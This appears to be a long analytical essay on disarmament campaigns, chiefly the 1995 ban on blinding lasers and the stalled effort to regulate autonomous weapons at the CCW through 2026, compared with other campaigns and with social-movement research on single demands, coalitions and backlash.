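Campaigners against landmines and small arms could show governments the people these weapons had injured. People who oppose a weapon before anyone has used it can only predict its victims, but they face less resistance because no army depends on it yet. Two such efforts went through the CCW, the consensus forum that produced the weak 1996 rules on landmines. Governments banned blinding lasers there in 1995. They have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014 but still have no treaty.

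### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but laser light can also injure eyes. According to FAS, an American scientists' organisation, looking directly at even a weak beam can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, and a stronger beam can cause bleeding inside the eye. One soldier could carry a laser built to blind people, and the victims might notice nothing until they lost their sight.

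Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The ICRC then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 with laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists, officers and lawyers. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who edited the published findings of these meetings, gives an insider's account of the protocol in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The main legal question was whether deliberate blinding would break the old rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Some defenders argued that blinding a soldier was kinder than killing one. The ICRC replied that armies would use lasers alongside guns and shells, so blindings would add to deaths instead of replacing them. Doctors also could not repair a burned retina.

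Human Rights Watch concentrated on the United States. In 1995 it published details of several American laser programmes, including a device that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and lobbied the Pentagon and Congress for a ban. A Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that year, which made the danger to American troops easier to imagine.

The American government changed its position quickly. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, told a preparatory meeting that the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate battlefield lasers "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In September the Pentagon renounced the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. On 13 October the CCW's review conference in Vienna adopted the ban by consensus, at the same session where governments failed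 to agree on landmines.

### What the laser protocol left lawful

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also bars governments from transferring such weapons to anyone. When governments use other lasers, they must take all feasible precautions against blinding people, including training their troops. The protocol does not cover blindness that is an incidental effect of a lawful military laser.

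A tank crew might measure the distance to an enemy tank with a laser and permanently blind the gunner, who is looking through a magnifying sight. This would not break the ban, because the range-finder was not built to blind anyone. Sweeping a trench with a laser built to burn soldiers' eyes would break it. A laser designed to attack binoculars is a harder case, because it could easily blind the person holding them, but the ban's wording does not prohibit it.

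On the four measures, the ban was narrow in scope and fairly shallow. It covered use and transfer, but not research, production or possession. Within that scope it was strict, since it barred states from using the weapons even in retaliation.

The ban's wording helps explain why the major powers accepted it, since they could keep the range-finders, bomb guidance and anti-sensor lasers they valued. The weapon they gave up was also one that poorer armies and terrorists might copy cheaply and turn on expensively trained pilots, and few jobs or careers depended on it. The American government was giving up little, although publicity probably hastened its decision, because Human Rights Watch had made the programmes an embarrassment within months of the review conference.

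The protocol has kept its members' support, and there is no public record of an army using purpose-built blinding lasers on a large scale since. That is weaker evidence of success than a destroyed stockpile. As with poison gas, it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the law and how much from armies having better weapons. The case shows that a consensus forum can ban a weapon in advance when the strongest states do not much want it.

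### A campaign against "killer robots"

Human Rights Watch and other groups, several of them with experience of the landmine campaign, founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in London in April 2013. They wanted governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any army fielded them.

This was a single demand, like the landmine ban, and just as strict. But the laser protocol addressed one kind of injury, whereas autonomy is a way of controlling almost any weapon, from a small drone to a warship. The campaign also wanted to stop development, which the laser protocol did not prohibit.

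Campaigners' objections to autonomous weapons were partly practical and partly moral. A machine might mistake a farmer carrying a tool for a fighter carrying a rifle, and courts might be unable to hold anyone responsible for the death. Campaigners also thought it was wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate it became. Defenders of the technology answered that software does not panic or seek revenge and might eventually kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. That argument depends on how well future machines perform, so neither side could settle it in 2012.

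### Defining a weapon that does not yet exist

Governments could not agree on which weapons they were discussing. In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) similarly defines them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Under this definition, autonomous weapons were not new. Some naval guns had been shooting down incoming missiles automatically for decades, and Israel had sold a drone that searched for enemy radars and dived into them.

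Other governments set a much higher threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. British military doctrine in 2011 reserved the term for a system that could understand its commander's broader intent, which no machine could do. In 2018 China proposed a list of characteristics that included being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn beyond what its makers expected. China also said that year that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. Since hardly any army would want a weapon it could not switch off, such a ban would have restricted China very little.

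A low threshold for autonomy would outlaw defences that navies already relied on, while a high one would outlaw nothing anyone planned to build. Landmine negotiators had less of this problem because they could examine existing mines and argue about fuses. Autonomy also arrives gradually. At first, a drone's pilot may steer it all the way to a truck. After a modest improvement, the pilot picks the truck and software follows it for the last few hundred metres. Later, the software proposes trucks and the pilot has three seconds to approve each one, and eventually no approval is needed. The drone can look the same throughout, and its owner can change its category with a software update.

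This also makes a ban hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 INF Treaty. According to the paper, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have no comparable physical measurement for AI, and methods for reading the internal workings of a neural network are not yet reliable enough for rival experts to accept the results. Drafters of a ban on superintelligence have a related problem, which is how to define it.

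### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British member of the campaign, proposed in 2013 that governments require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Lawyers would not have to define autonomous weapons, because they could describe what a person must know and do instead of how sophisticated the machine is. A commander might have to understand how the weapon recognises targets, limit the area and time in which it operates, and be able to stop it.

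The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular with governments and campaigners, partly because it was vague. Someone who wanted a total ban could accept it, and so could an officer who wanted better training for operators. The United States objected to it and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own policy. Under that wording, the appropriate level for some attacks could be very low.

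A requirement for meaningful human control was a better basis for law than a description of a future machine, because governments could apply it to weapons that nobody had yet thought of. But governments would still have to decide what counted as "meaningful". For example, an operator who approves 50 targets an hour on the advice of software is formally in control, but that control may not be meaningful.

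### Ten years of talks in Geneva

CCW members held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and set up a formal group of governmental experts, which began work in 2017. In 2019 they agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles.

The sixth review conference, in December 2021, could have opened negotiations. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked progress towards binding rules, while Amnesty International UK singled out Russia and the United States, which were both investing heavily in the weapons. Governments agreed only that the experts should meet for ten more days in 2022.

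In November 2023 the members gave the experts a new task, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this was not a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft, known as the rolling text, from one session to the next. At the September 2025 session Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

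### From a ban to a two-part proposal

By then the campaign was no longer asking simply for a ban. From about 2019 it called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2021 the ICRC proposed a similar plan, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would require human supervision and limits on what kinds of target they strike, where and for how long they operate, and how many strikes they make.

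A ship's missile defence could therefore remain legal if its crew supervised it, while a drone that hunted people would be illegal. This removed one of the best objections to the original demand. It also made the campaign's request longer and harder to explain, because the treaty would now contain two kinds of rule and a boundary between them.

The change did not noticeably split the campaign. By early 2024 it had more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries, and no large group had left to run a rival campaign for a total ban. The campaign kept its name and its simplest message. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a web page from 2026, still invites readers to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots", while describing the official policy as new law to ensure human control over force. This difference probably helped keep the campaign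 together, because members who had joined for a ban could keep using the word.

It also brought in more governments. Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in 2020, but by October 2023 Stop Killer Robots (2023) counted 100 that wanted to negotiate new law. Some of this growth may reflect rising concern about drones, and supporting negotiations is easier than supporting a ban. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also adopted the two-part approach and called for a binding agreement by 2026. He and the ICRC's president issued a joint appeal in October 2023.

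Governments that accepted the two-part structure disagreed about what each part should contain. France, Germany and several others favoured prohibiting weapons that could not comply with the existing laws of war and regulating the rest. Those weapons were already unlawful to use, so the prohibition would have added much less than the campaign wanted. As with the nuclear freeze in Congress, sympathetic governments could adopt the structure of the demand while weakening its substance. The two-part proposal kept the campaigners together, but it made the majority of states that supported it look more united than they were.

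### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Governments vote on disarmament resolutions first in the Assembly's First Committee and then in the full Assembly. The committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as WILPF UK's *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed* reports.

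In the full Assembly, support rose from 152 votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024, a total that Human Rights Watch (2024) called a record. Support in the committee was flatter. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that the committee approved the 2024 resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The following year the vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and in October 2026 a further resolution received 163 votes. Such totals vary by several votes depending on which delegations are present, so they show broad and steady support but not a growing movement of states.

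The countries that withheld support matter more than the vote total. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists China, India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine among those that abstained, along with Poland and the three Baltic states, all four of which announced in 2025 that they would withdraw from the landmine treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one.

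The resolutions were modest. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York, which officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The 2025 resolution urged the experts in Geneva to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) puts it. A government could vote for either without supporting a treaty, and many that did still wanted the main talks to stay in Geneva.

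### The review conference of November 2026

The experts finished their three-year mandate in September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. A month earlier, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had welcomed the draft and said it reflected areas where governments' views had converged. But Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls the report the experts adopted "heavily watered-down".

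The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported the proposal, and about a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, by the campaign's count, 98 of the convention's 128 parties supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

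The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient. Løvold describes the concessions the majority made on the last night to win both countries over. The proposed protocol first became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one that would contain "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, a still weaker version left the legal status open but kept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been dropped.

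The conference told the experts to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), tired negotiators defended the outcome as better than nothing and as proof that UN disarmament talks could still work. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the outcome would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

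The Swiss view has some merit, since the new mandate refers to an instrument and no longer just to its elements. But Russia and the United States can still block both the experts' text in 2028 and any decision to make it binding.

### Use on the battlefield

The campaign against autonomous weapons can no longer call its demand fully pre-emptive. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that forces there had programmed the drones to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen a target by itself.

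The war in Ukraine gave both armies a practical reason to use more autonomy. Jamming cuts the radio link between a pilot and a drone, so developers added software that can complete an attack after the link fails. In many of these attacks a person has already picked the target, so the weapon doesn't meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Armies in Gaza and elsewhere have also used AI to suggest targets for people to approve.

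Observers disagree about how widely autonomous weapons are used. The ICRC said in August 2026 that they were "already a reality" and spreading fast. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but adds that armies have not deployed them widely. Both accounts could be true if the technology is spreading from a small base. The extent of use is hard to check because it is rarely possible to tell from wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

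### Why there is still no treaty

The campaign against autonomous weapons may have asked for too much at the start. It wanted to stop the development of a technology with many military uses, which committed its supporters to a long argument about definitions while the technology was still changing. The laser ban suggests that campaigners could have asked first for a ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and left ship defences and anti-radar drones for later. This would have been easier to explain than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But governments would still have argued about whether a weapon aimed at a truck was aimed at its driver.

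After November 2026, it is hard to blame the present deadlock on the size of the demand. The campaign had accepted regulation for many systems years earlier, and in the final hours its allies also gave up the promise of a binding treaty, but Russia still would not agree to "negotiate". Its diplomats may have feared that a weak text would lead to a strong one, as the gun lobby feared with the small arms programme. If so, a smaller opening demand would have alarmed them too.

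A better-supported criticism is that the campaign stayed too long in the wrong forum. When the 2021 conference failed, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, already wanted willing governments to negotiate a treaty separately, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. By 2023 the campaign itself, Stop Killer Robots, was saying in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* that ten years of talks had failed. Løvold now thinks that serious governments will have to look elsewhere. A reader of his article adds that the CCW has achieved nothing of substance since 1995. That is a little harsh, since its members tightened the rules on mines in 1996 and agreed on a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, but they have banned no new kind of weapon since blinding lasers.

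Governments had reasons to stay in the CCW. The main military powers take part in it, and a treaty without them would not restrain the countries most likely to build these weapons. The laser ban also showed that the American position could change within a year. A separate process would start with fewer states than the Assembly votes suggest. At least 60 of the 163 governments that supported the 2026 resolution were not on the campaign's list of 98, although that list may cover only members of the CCW. But the weapons went from prediction to limited use while the talks continued, and armies that already own a weapon are harder to persuade.

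State interests best explain the major powers' position. The United States and Russia expect autonomous weapons to matter in future wars, and each suspects that the other would cheat on a ban that inspectors could not verify. Ukraine and its neighbours have a more immediate concern, since autonomy might help a smaller army resist a larger one. Wording that placed real limits on these weapons was unlikely to satisfy all these states by 2026. American officials could reverse their policy on blinding lasers in 1995 because they were giving up a minor weapon and keeping the lasers they needed.

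Despite these interests, other governments could still have made their own treaty, as they did with landmines. Members would have had to keep their weapons under human control, and the campaign could have used the treaty's rules to criticise countries that stayed out. But the treaty might have resembled the nuclear ban more than the landmine ban, with many members that had little to give up and most of the leading developers outside it.

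## What the campaigns have in common and where they differ

The table compares at least eleven demands that these campaigns produced. The columns from "Asks" to "Depth" describe the demand. The others cover how the states that owned or were developing the weapon responded, and what happened to policy, the coalition and the opposition. Policy success is "high" if many states accepted nearly all of the demand and acted on it. It is "part" if they accepted a weaker version, or accepted the rule without changing much, and "low" if they made no binding commitment.

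| Demand | Asks | Scope | Strictness | Depth | Possessor states | Policy success | Cohesion | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using gas, 1920s | several | wide | conditional | use | most joined | part | weak | strong |
| Ban on possessing chemical weapons, 1993 | one | wide | strict | possession | largest joined | high | no mass campaign | little |
| End to nuclear tests, 1957–63 | one | wide | strict | testing | three of four accepted a partial ban | part | split in 1960 | some |
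| Nuclear freeze, 1980–87 | one | wide | conditional | testing, production, deployment | US refused | low | high until 1984 | strong |
| Landmine ban, 1992–97 | one, plus aid | narrow | strict | possession | many joined, not the largest | high | high | little |
| Cluster munition ban, 2006–08 | one | narrow | few exceptions | possession | many joined, not the largest | high | high | little |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2007–17 | one | wide | strict | possession | none joined | part | high | some |
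| Small arms agenda, 1998–2006 | many | wide | mixed | mixed | accepted non-binding rules | low | loose | strong |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2003–14 | one | very wide | lenient | transfer | some joined, not the US or Russia | part | high | strong |
| Blinding laser ban, 1986–95 | one | narrow | strict | use, transfer | accepted | high | high | little |
| Autonomous weapons, 2012–26 | one, later in two parts | wide | strict, later mixed | development, production, use | US and Russia opposed | low | high | some |

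Several of these codes are debatable. Supporters of the nuclear ban won the treaty they had asked for, which is a high success if measured by legal texts but a low one if measured by warheads dismantled. The 1993 chemical weapons ban fits the list awkwardly because it was mostly the work of governments and industry.

### Winning with one demand

The landmine, cluster munition and laser campaigns each made one main demand and got most of it, while the small arms campaign made many and got a non-binding document. Two episodes from other campaigns also support making a single demand. The gas ban of 1922 failed because negotiators had attached it to rules on submarines, and talks on nuclear testing became simpler once Western governments stopped tying them to wider disarmament.

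The freeze campaign is the clearest evidence against the claim that a single demand wins more. Its organisers kept to one demand for about three years and won almost every referendum, but the superpowers never negotiated a freeze. The campaigns against nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons also kept to one demand each, and the main military powers rejected both demands.

These cases are also a weaker test of the claim than they seem, because nine of the eleven campaigns made a single demand. Four of those nine had high success, and neither of the other two did. But assigning four "high" scores at random among the eleven campaigns would leave both of those two without one 38 per cent of the time.

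Comparing campaigns about the same weapon is useful because its military value changes less between them. Small arms campaigners failed to win binding law with a long agenda but succeeded when they concentrated on an arms trade treaty. By then, however, the United States had changed its position and supporters could adopt the treaty by majority vote. Campaigners on autonomous weapons moved the other way, from a simple ban to a two-part proposal. They gained support among governments but still have no treaty.

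A smaller request isn't necessarily easier to win either. FutureEd's *Science of Advocacy* (2019), from an American education think tank, argues that modest changes are the hardest to secure. It compares policy to an object on a table, where a push strong enough to move the object at all is more likely to move it a foot than an inch. The export ban on gas proposed in 1925 fits this view, because delegates found it harder to accept than the ban on use that replaced it. The laser ban is a counterexample, since the major powers accepted it largely because it required so little of them.

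### Gamson's 53 groups and their critics

The sociologist William Gamson tested similar claims on a larger sample. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. He measured success by whether a group's opponents accepted it as a legitimate spokesman and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reports that groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. Successful groups also tended to be centralised, bureaucratic and free of factions.

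Gamson published his data, so other researchers could check his work. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) describes their main objections. The fate of one group may depend on another's, so the 53 cases are not fully independent. A large share of the groups were trade unions. Gamson also compared one trait at a time, which cannot separate causes that occur together. For example, if single-issue groups were also more centralised, he might have credited their success to the single issue when centralisation was responsible.

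Four teams reanalysed the data with more advanced statistics, and three of them broadly supported Gamson:

- Steedly and Foley (1979) found that success depended most on not trying to displace an opponent. Next came the number of alliances, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to use sanctions, in that order.
- Mirowsky and Ross (1981) found that a group's own beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more than outside support or the political situation.
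- Frey and colleagues (1992) also found that groups did better if they avoided factions and did not try to displace anyone.
- Goldstone (1980) found that organisation and tactics had no effect, and argued that national crises were what mattered.

Gamson's finding gives some support to campaigns with a single demand, but it does not establish that the number of demands explains their success. A group with one issue can still want to abolish its opponent, and a group with six can ask for something mild on each. Steedly and Foley ranked limited goals only fourth among the factors associated with success, behind alliances, which a campaign might win by adding its allies' concerns to its own. The groups studied were also American and mostly faced American opponents, whereas a weapons treaty needs the consent of rival governments.

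### Weapons that governments could spare

A weapon's military usefulness explains the campaigns' results better than the number of demands they made. The four most successful demands concerned weapons that most of the governments involved could give up fairly easily. The largest owners of poison gas had nuclear weapons by 1993, most armies could replace mines and cluster munitions, and few military careers depended on blinding lasers. The three least successful demands concerned nuclear arsenals, guns and autonomous weapons, which major governments consider important to their security.

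This explanation is partly circular, because the best evidence that a government could spare a weapon is often that it gave the weapon up. The Pentagon insisted in 1997 that it needed mines in Korea, and both armies in Ukraine have used mines and cluster munitions. A fair test would rate each weapon's usefulness from budgets and military plans written before the campaign began.

A visible grievance also helped some campaigns. Parents worried about fallout in milk, and surgeons treated the victims of mines. But governments banned blinding lasers before the weapons had blinded many soldiers, and there is no comparable ban on guns, although they killed far more people than mines did. A visible grievance therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban.

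Divisions among powerful people match the campaigns' outcomes somewhat better. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs over to the test ban in 1963, and retired generals supported the landmine ban. In 1926, by contrast, the American administration failed to get the War Department to support the Geneva Protocol. The nuclear freeze campaign divided Congress but never won over the White House, which would have had to negotiate the freeze.

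Sponsor states mattered too. Canada took the landmine talks out of a forum that worked by consensus, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others have sponsored rules on autonomous weapons, but so far inside a forum where Russia can block them. Governments are more likely to sponsor a campaign they expect to succeed, though, so sponsorship is not an entirely separate cause of success.

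Eleven campaigns are too few to separate these four explanations (usefulness, grievance, divided elites and a sponsor). Even if each is treated as either present or absent, they can combine in sixteen ways.

Campaigns that differ in only one respect would make a better comparison. *The Efficacy Of Protest* comes closer to this by comparing four campaigns that one animal rights group in Seattle ran against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and fur shops. The tactics, organisation and political setting were similar, yet some campaigns did better than others. This suggests that a campaign's subject can matter a good deal.

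### Keeping a coalition together

The weapons campaigns better support the claim that a single demand holds a coalition together. The landmine and autonomous weapons campaigns both kept hundreds of organisations behind a common position for years. The freeze campaign did the same until the House of Representatives passed a version of its resolution. The small arms network kept some 300 groups together with a loose agenda, but three of its leading members soon started a separate project with more achievable goals. The main exception is SANE, whose members agreed on a test ban but split over whether communists could belong.

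A single demand can divide a group if some members would lose something if it were met. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) describes how many members with union ties left the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, after it decided to support the Equal Rights Amendment. The amendment would have written women's legal equality into the Constitution, but it would also have invalidated special protections for working women that trade unions had long defended. The landmine campaign avoided this problem because none of its members stood to lose anything from a ban.

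The contrast between the landmine campaign's professional staff and SANE's volunteers suggests that how long a coalition lasts also depends on its members. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010), which draws on the periodicals of two American women's suffrage organisations from 1910 to 1930, finds that single-issue organisations respond more quickly to changes around them. If that holds more widely, a single demand may help a campaign recruit during a crisis but also make it more likely to lose members once the crisis passes, as the movement against testing did after 1963.

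In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics who study protest named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the main internal threats to a movement's success. This is expert opinion, however, and infighting may also start because a campaign is already failing for other reasons.

### What adding a policy does to public support

Surveys make it easier to test whether extra demands attract people or drive them away. Researchers can show different versions of a proposal to randomly chosen groups, so any difference in average support should come from the proposal rather than from who read it.

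Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes found in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020) that adding social and economic measures made climate policy more popular in the United States. According to the Climate Advocacy Lab's summary, support was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for climate packages that included a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean energy jobs.

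A later experiment had less encouraging results. *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative. Everyone rated four climate policies, including a carbon tax. One group saw each policy on its own, and four other groups saw it paired with a policy from another area. The researchers scored answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

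| Added policy | Change in average support |
|---|---:|
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 |
| A pause in new environmental regulations | −0.08 |

The first two changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The largest loss, 0.08, is about a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring answers, such as "slightly support" and "strongly support".

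Each loss of support came mainly from one political side. The pause in regulations, intended to attract conservatives, reduced average support among the more committed liberals from 0.71 to 0.59 and barely changed it among the more committed conservatives (0.44 to 0.46). Social justice measures lowered these conservatives' support to 0.37 without a clear gain among liberals. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like.

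The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Marshall and colleagues report that the gain in the 2020 study came from Democrats, while Republican support did not change. The closest match in their own study, economic redistribution, did no harm either. It included union jobs, but also tax increases and a public health insurance option, so the packages differed. Together, the studies suggest that adding a demand is fairly safe if existing supporters like it and others don't much mind it. They offer little support for combining one demand from the left with one from the right.

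This makes it less likely that members will put up with demands they dislike, at least when those demands come from the other political camp. But the evidence is indirect. People answering a survey lose nothing by withdrawing their support, whereas a union or church that leaves a coalition loses allies and influence, so organisations may tolerate more than individuals do.

### Narrow demands and backlash

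Whether a narrower demand provokes less backlash depends on what "narrower" means. The campaigns support the claim if "narrower" refers to scope. The three demands with a narrow scope, on landmines, cluster munitions and lasers, met little backlash, and all four demands that met strong backlash were wide in scope.

The campaigns don't support the claim if "narrower" means shallower. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but let armies make and store it, and it still provoked the lobby that defeated it in the Senate. The much deeper ban of 1993 had the chemical industry's support. Two of the four shallowest demands met strong backlash, while none of the five deepest did. The gun lobby also opposed the Arms Trade Treaty, despite its lenient terms.

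A better guide is whether an organised group expects to lose something it values. The Chemical Warfare Service feared for its budget in 1926, and gun owners feared losing their guns. Kennedy avoided a similar fight in 1963 by promising the weapons laboratories more work. *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) similarly found that groups which threaten to replace or destroy established ones usually fail. The resemblance is only partial, because women's peace groups opposed gas without trying to abolish the Chemical Warfare Service.

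Some of the opposition also predated the demand. Gun groups had organised internationally before the small arms network existed, and the White House attacked the freeze to protect a build-up it had already planned. A smaller demand might have given these opponents less material for their publicity, but it would not have removed their reasons to resist.

Moderate campaigners often worry that more radical allies will turn the public against the whole movement. Some researchers expect radicals to make moderates look reasonable by comparison, which they call a "radical flank effect". Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read about one activist group, whose aims and tactics varied at random, and then about a moderate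 group whose description was always the same.

In the first experiment, on animal rights, the group wanted either better farm conditions or an end to all human use of animals for food. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails at meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. In the second experiment, on climate change, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

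In the climate experiment, radical tactics by the first group slightly raised support for the moderate group, from 69 to 73 points out of 100. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it had radical aims, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

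On this evidence, a group that makes a sweeping demand loses some public sympathy but neither helps nor harms its moderate allies. The experiments cannot separate the effect of a demand's scope from the effect of its strictness, because the radical climate group wanted both to cover more uses of fossil fuels and to do so much faster.

Simpson and colleagues also point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast easier to notice. In a real dispute, opponents may persuade the public that the moderates and radicals are the same people, as Reagan tried to do when he linked the freeze to foreign agents. The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people, while much of the backlash against weapons campaigns came from lobbies and officials. The experiments therefore give only weak support to the argument that a militant wing would have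 helped the freeze.

### One author's estimates of what protest achieved

Charlie Harrison has tried to put numbers on the influence of protest. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, defines influence as the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. An influence of 20 per cent could mean, for example, that protest raised the chance of a policy change from 30 to 50 per cent. His estimates include:

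| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest |
|---|---:|
| Britain's emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70% |
| Cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60% |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50% |
| Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze" | 20–40% |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30% |
| National bans on ozone-destroying chemicals, late 1970s | 5–25% |
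| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15% |
| Stricter international rules on those chemicals, from 1990 | 1–10% |

These numbers are Harrison's own judgement. He spent only a few hours on most of the cases, warns that he may have missed important history, and discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. The description of Reagan's policy is also generous, since Reagan changed his language and opened talks but never accepted a freeze.

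Harrison estimates that protesters had more influence on their own governments than on international agreements, both for nuclear weapons and for ozone-destroying chemicals. This is plausible because a treaty also needs the support of other governments, which the protesters cannot vote out.

Harrison's cases do not favour single demands in particular. Opponents of the Harvard experiment, including Greenpeace and the indigenous Saami Council, made a very limited request and won within about a month. But they faced a university, which could cancel a test flight without losing much. Harrison gives his highest estimate to the protests of Extinction Rebellion, which had three demands.

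### Why a few famous cases settle little

Suppose that, of seven campaigns, the four with narrow demands succeed and the three with broad demands fail. This could be chance, although it looks like strong evidence that narrow demands work better. There are 35 ways to choose which four of the seven campaigns succeed, and only one of them picks all four narrow campaigns. If the kind of demand made no difference and every arrangement were equally likely, this split would occur 1 time in 35, or about 3 per cent of the time.

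A critic might call one of the narrow successes, perhaps the partial test ban, a failure because testing continued underground. There would then be three successes and four failures, and all the successes would be narrow in four of the 35 possible arrangements. This one debatable judgement would raise the probability of a result this favourable to narrow demands occurring by chance from 1 in 35 to 4 in 35, or about 11 per cent.

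"Narrow" could refer to the number of asks, scope, strictness or depth, and a researcher who tries all four measures has four chances to find a perfect split. If each measure had an independent 1 in 35 chance of producing one by luck, at least one would do so about 11 per cent of the time. The cases are also not all independent, because cluster munition and nuclear campaigners copied the landmine campaign. Counting all three as separate evidence exaggerates how much is known.

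All these figures depend on the cases having been chosen without regard to their outcomes, but campaigns become famous partly because of how they end. If there were 100 narrow campaigns and 100 broad ones, with ten winners in each group, narrowness would have made no difference. But if people remembered narrow campaigns mainly for their treaties and broad ones mainly for their crowds, a list of seven famous cases could easily contain four narrow winners and three broad losers, and even the 1 in 35 figure would be misleading.

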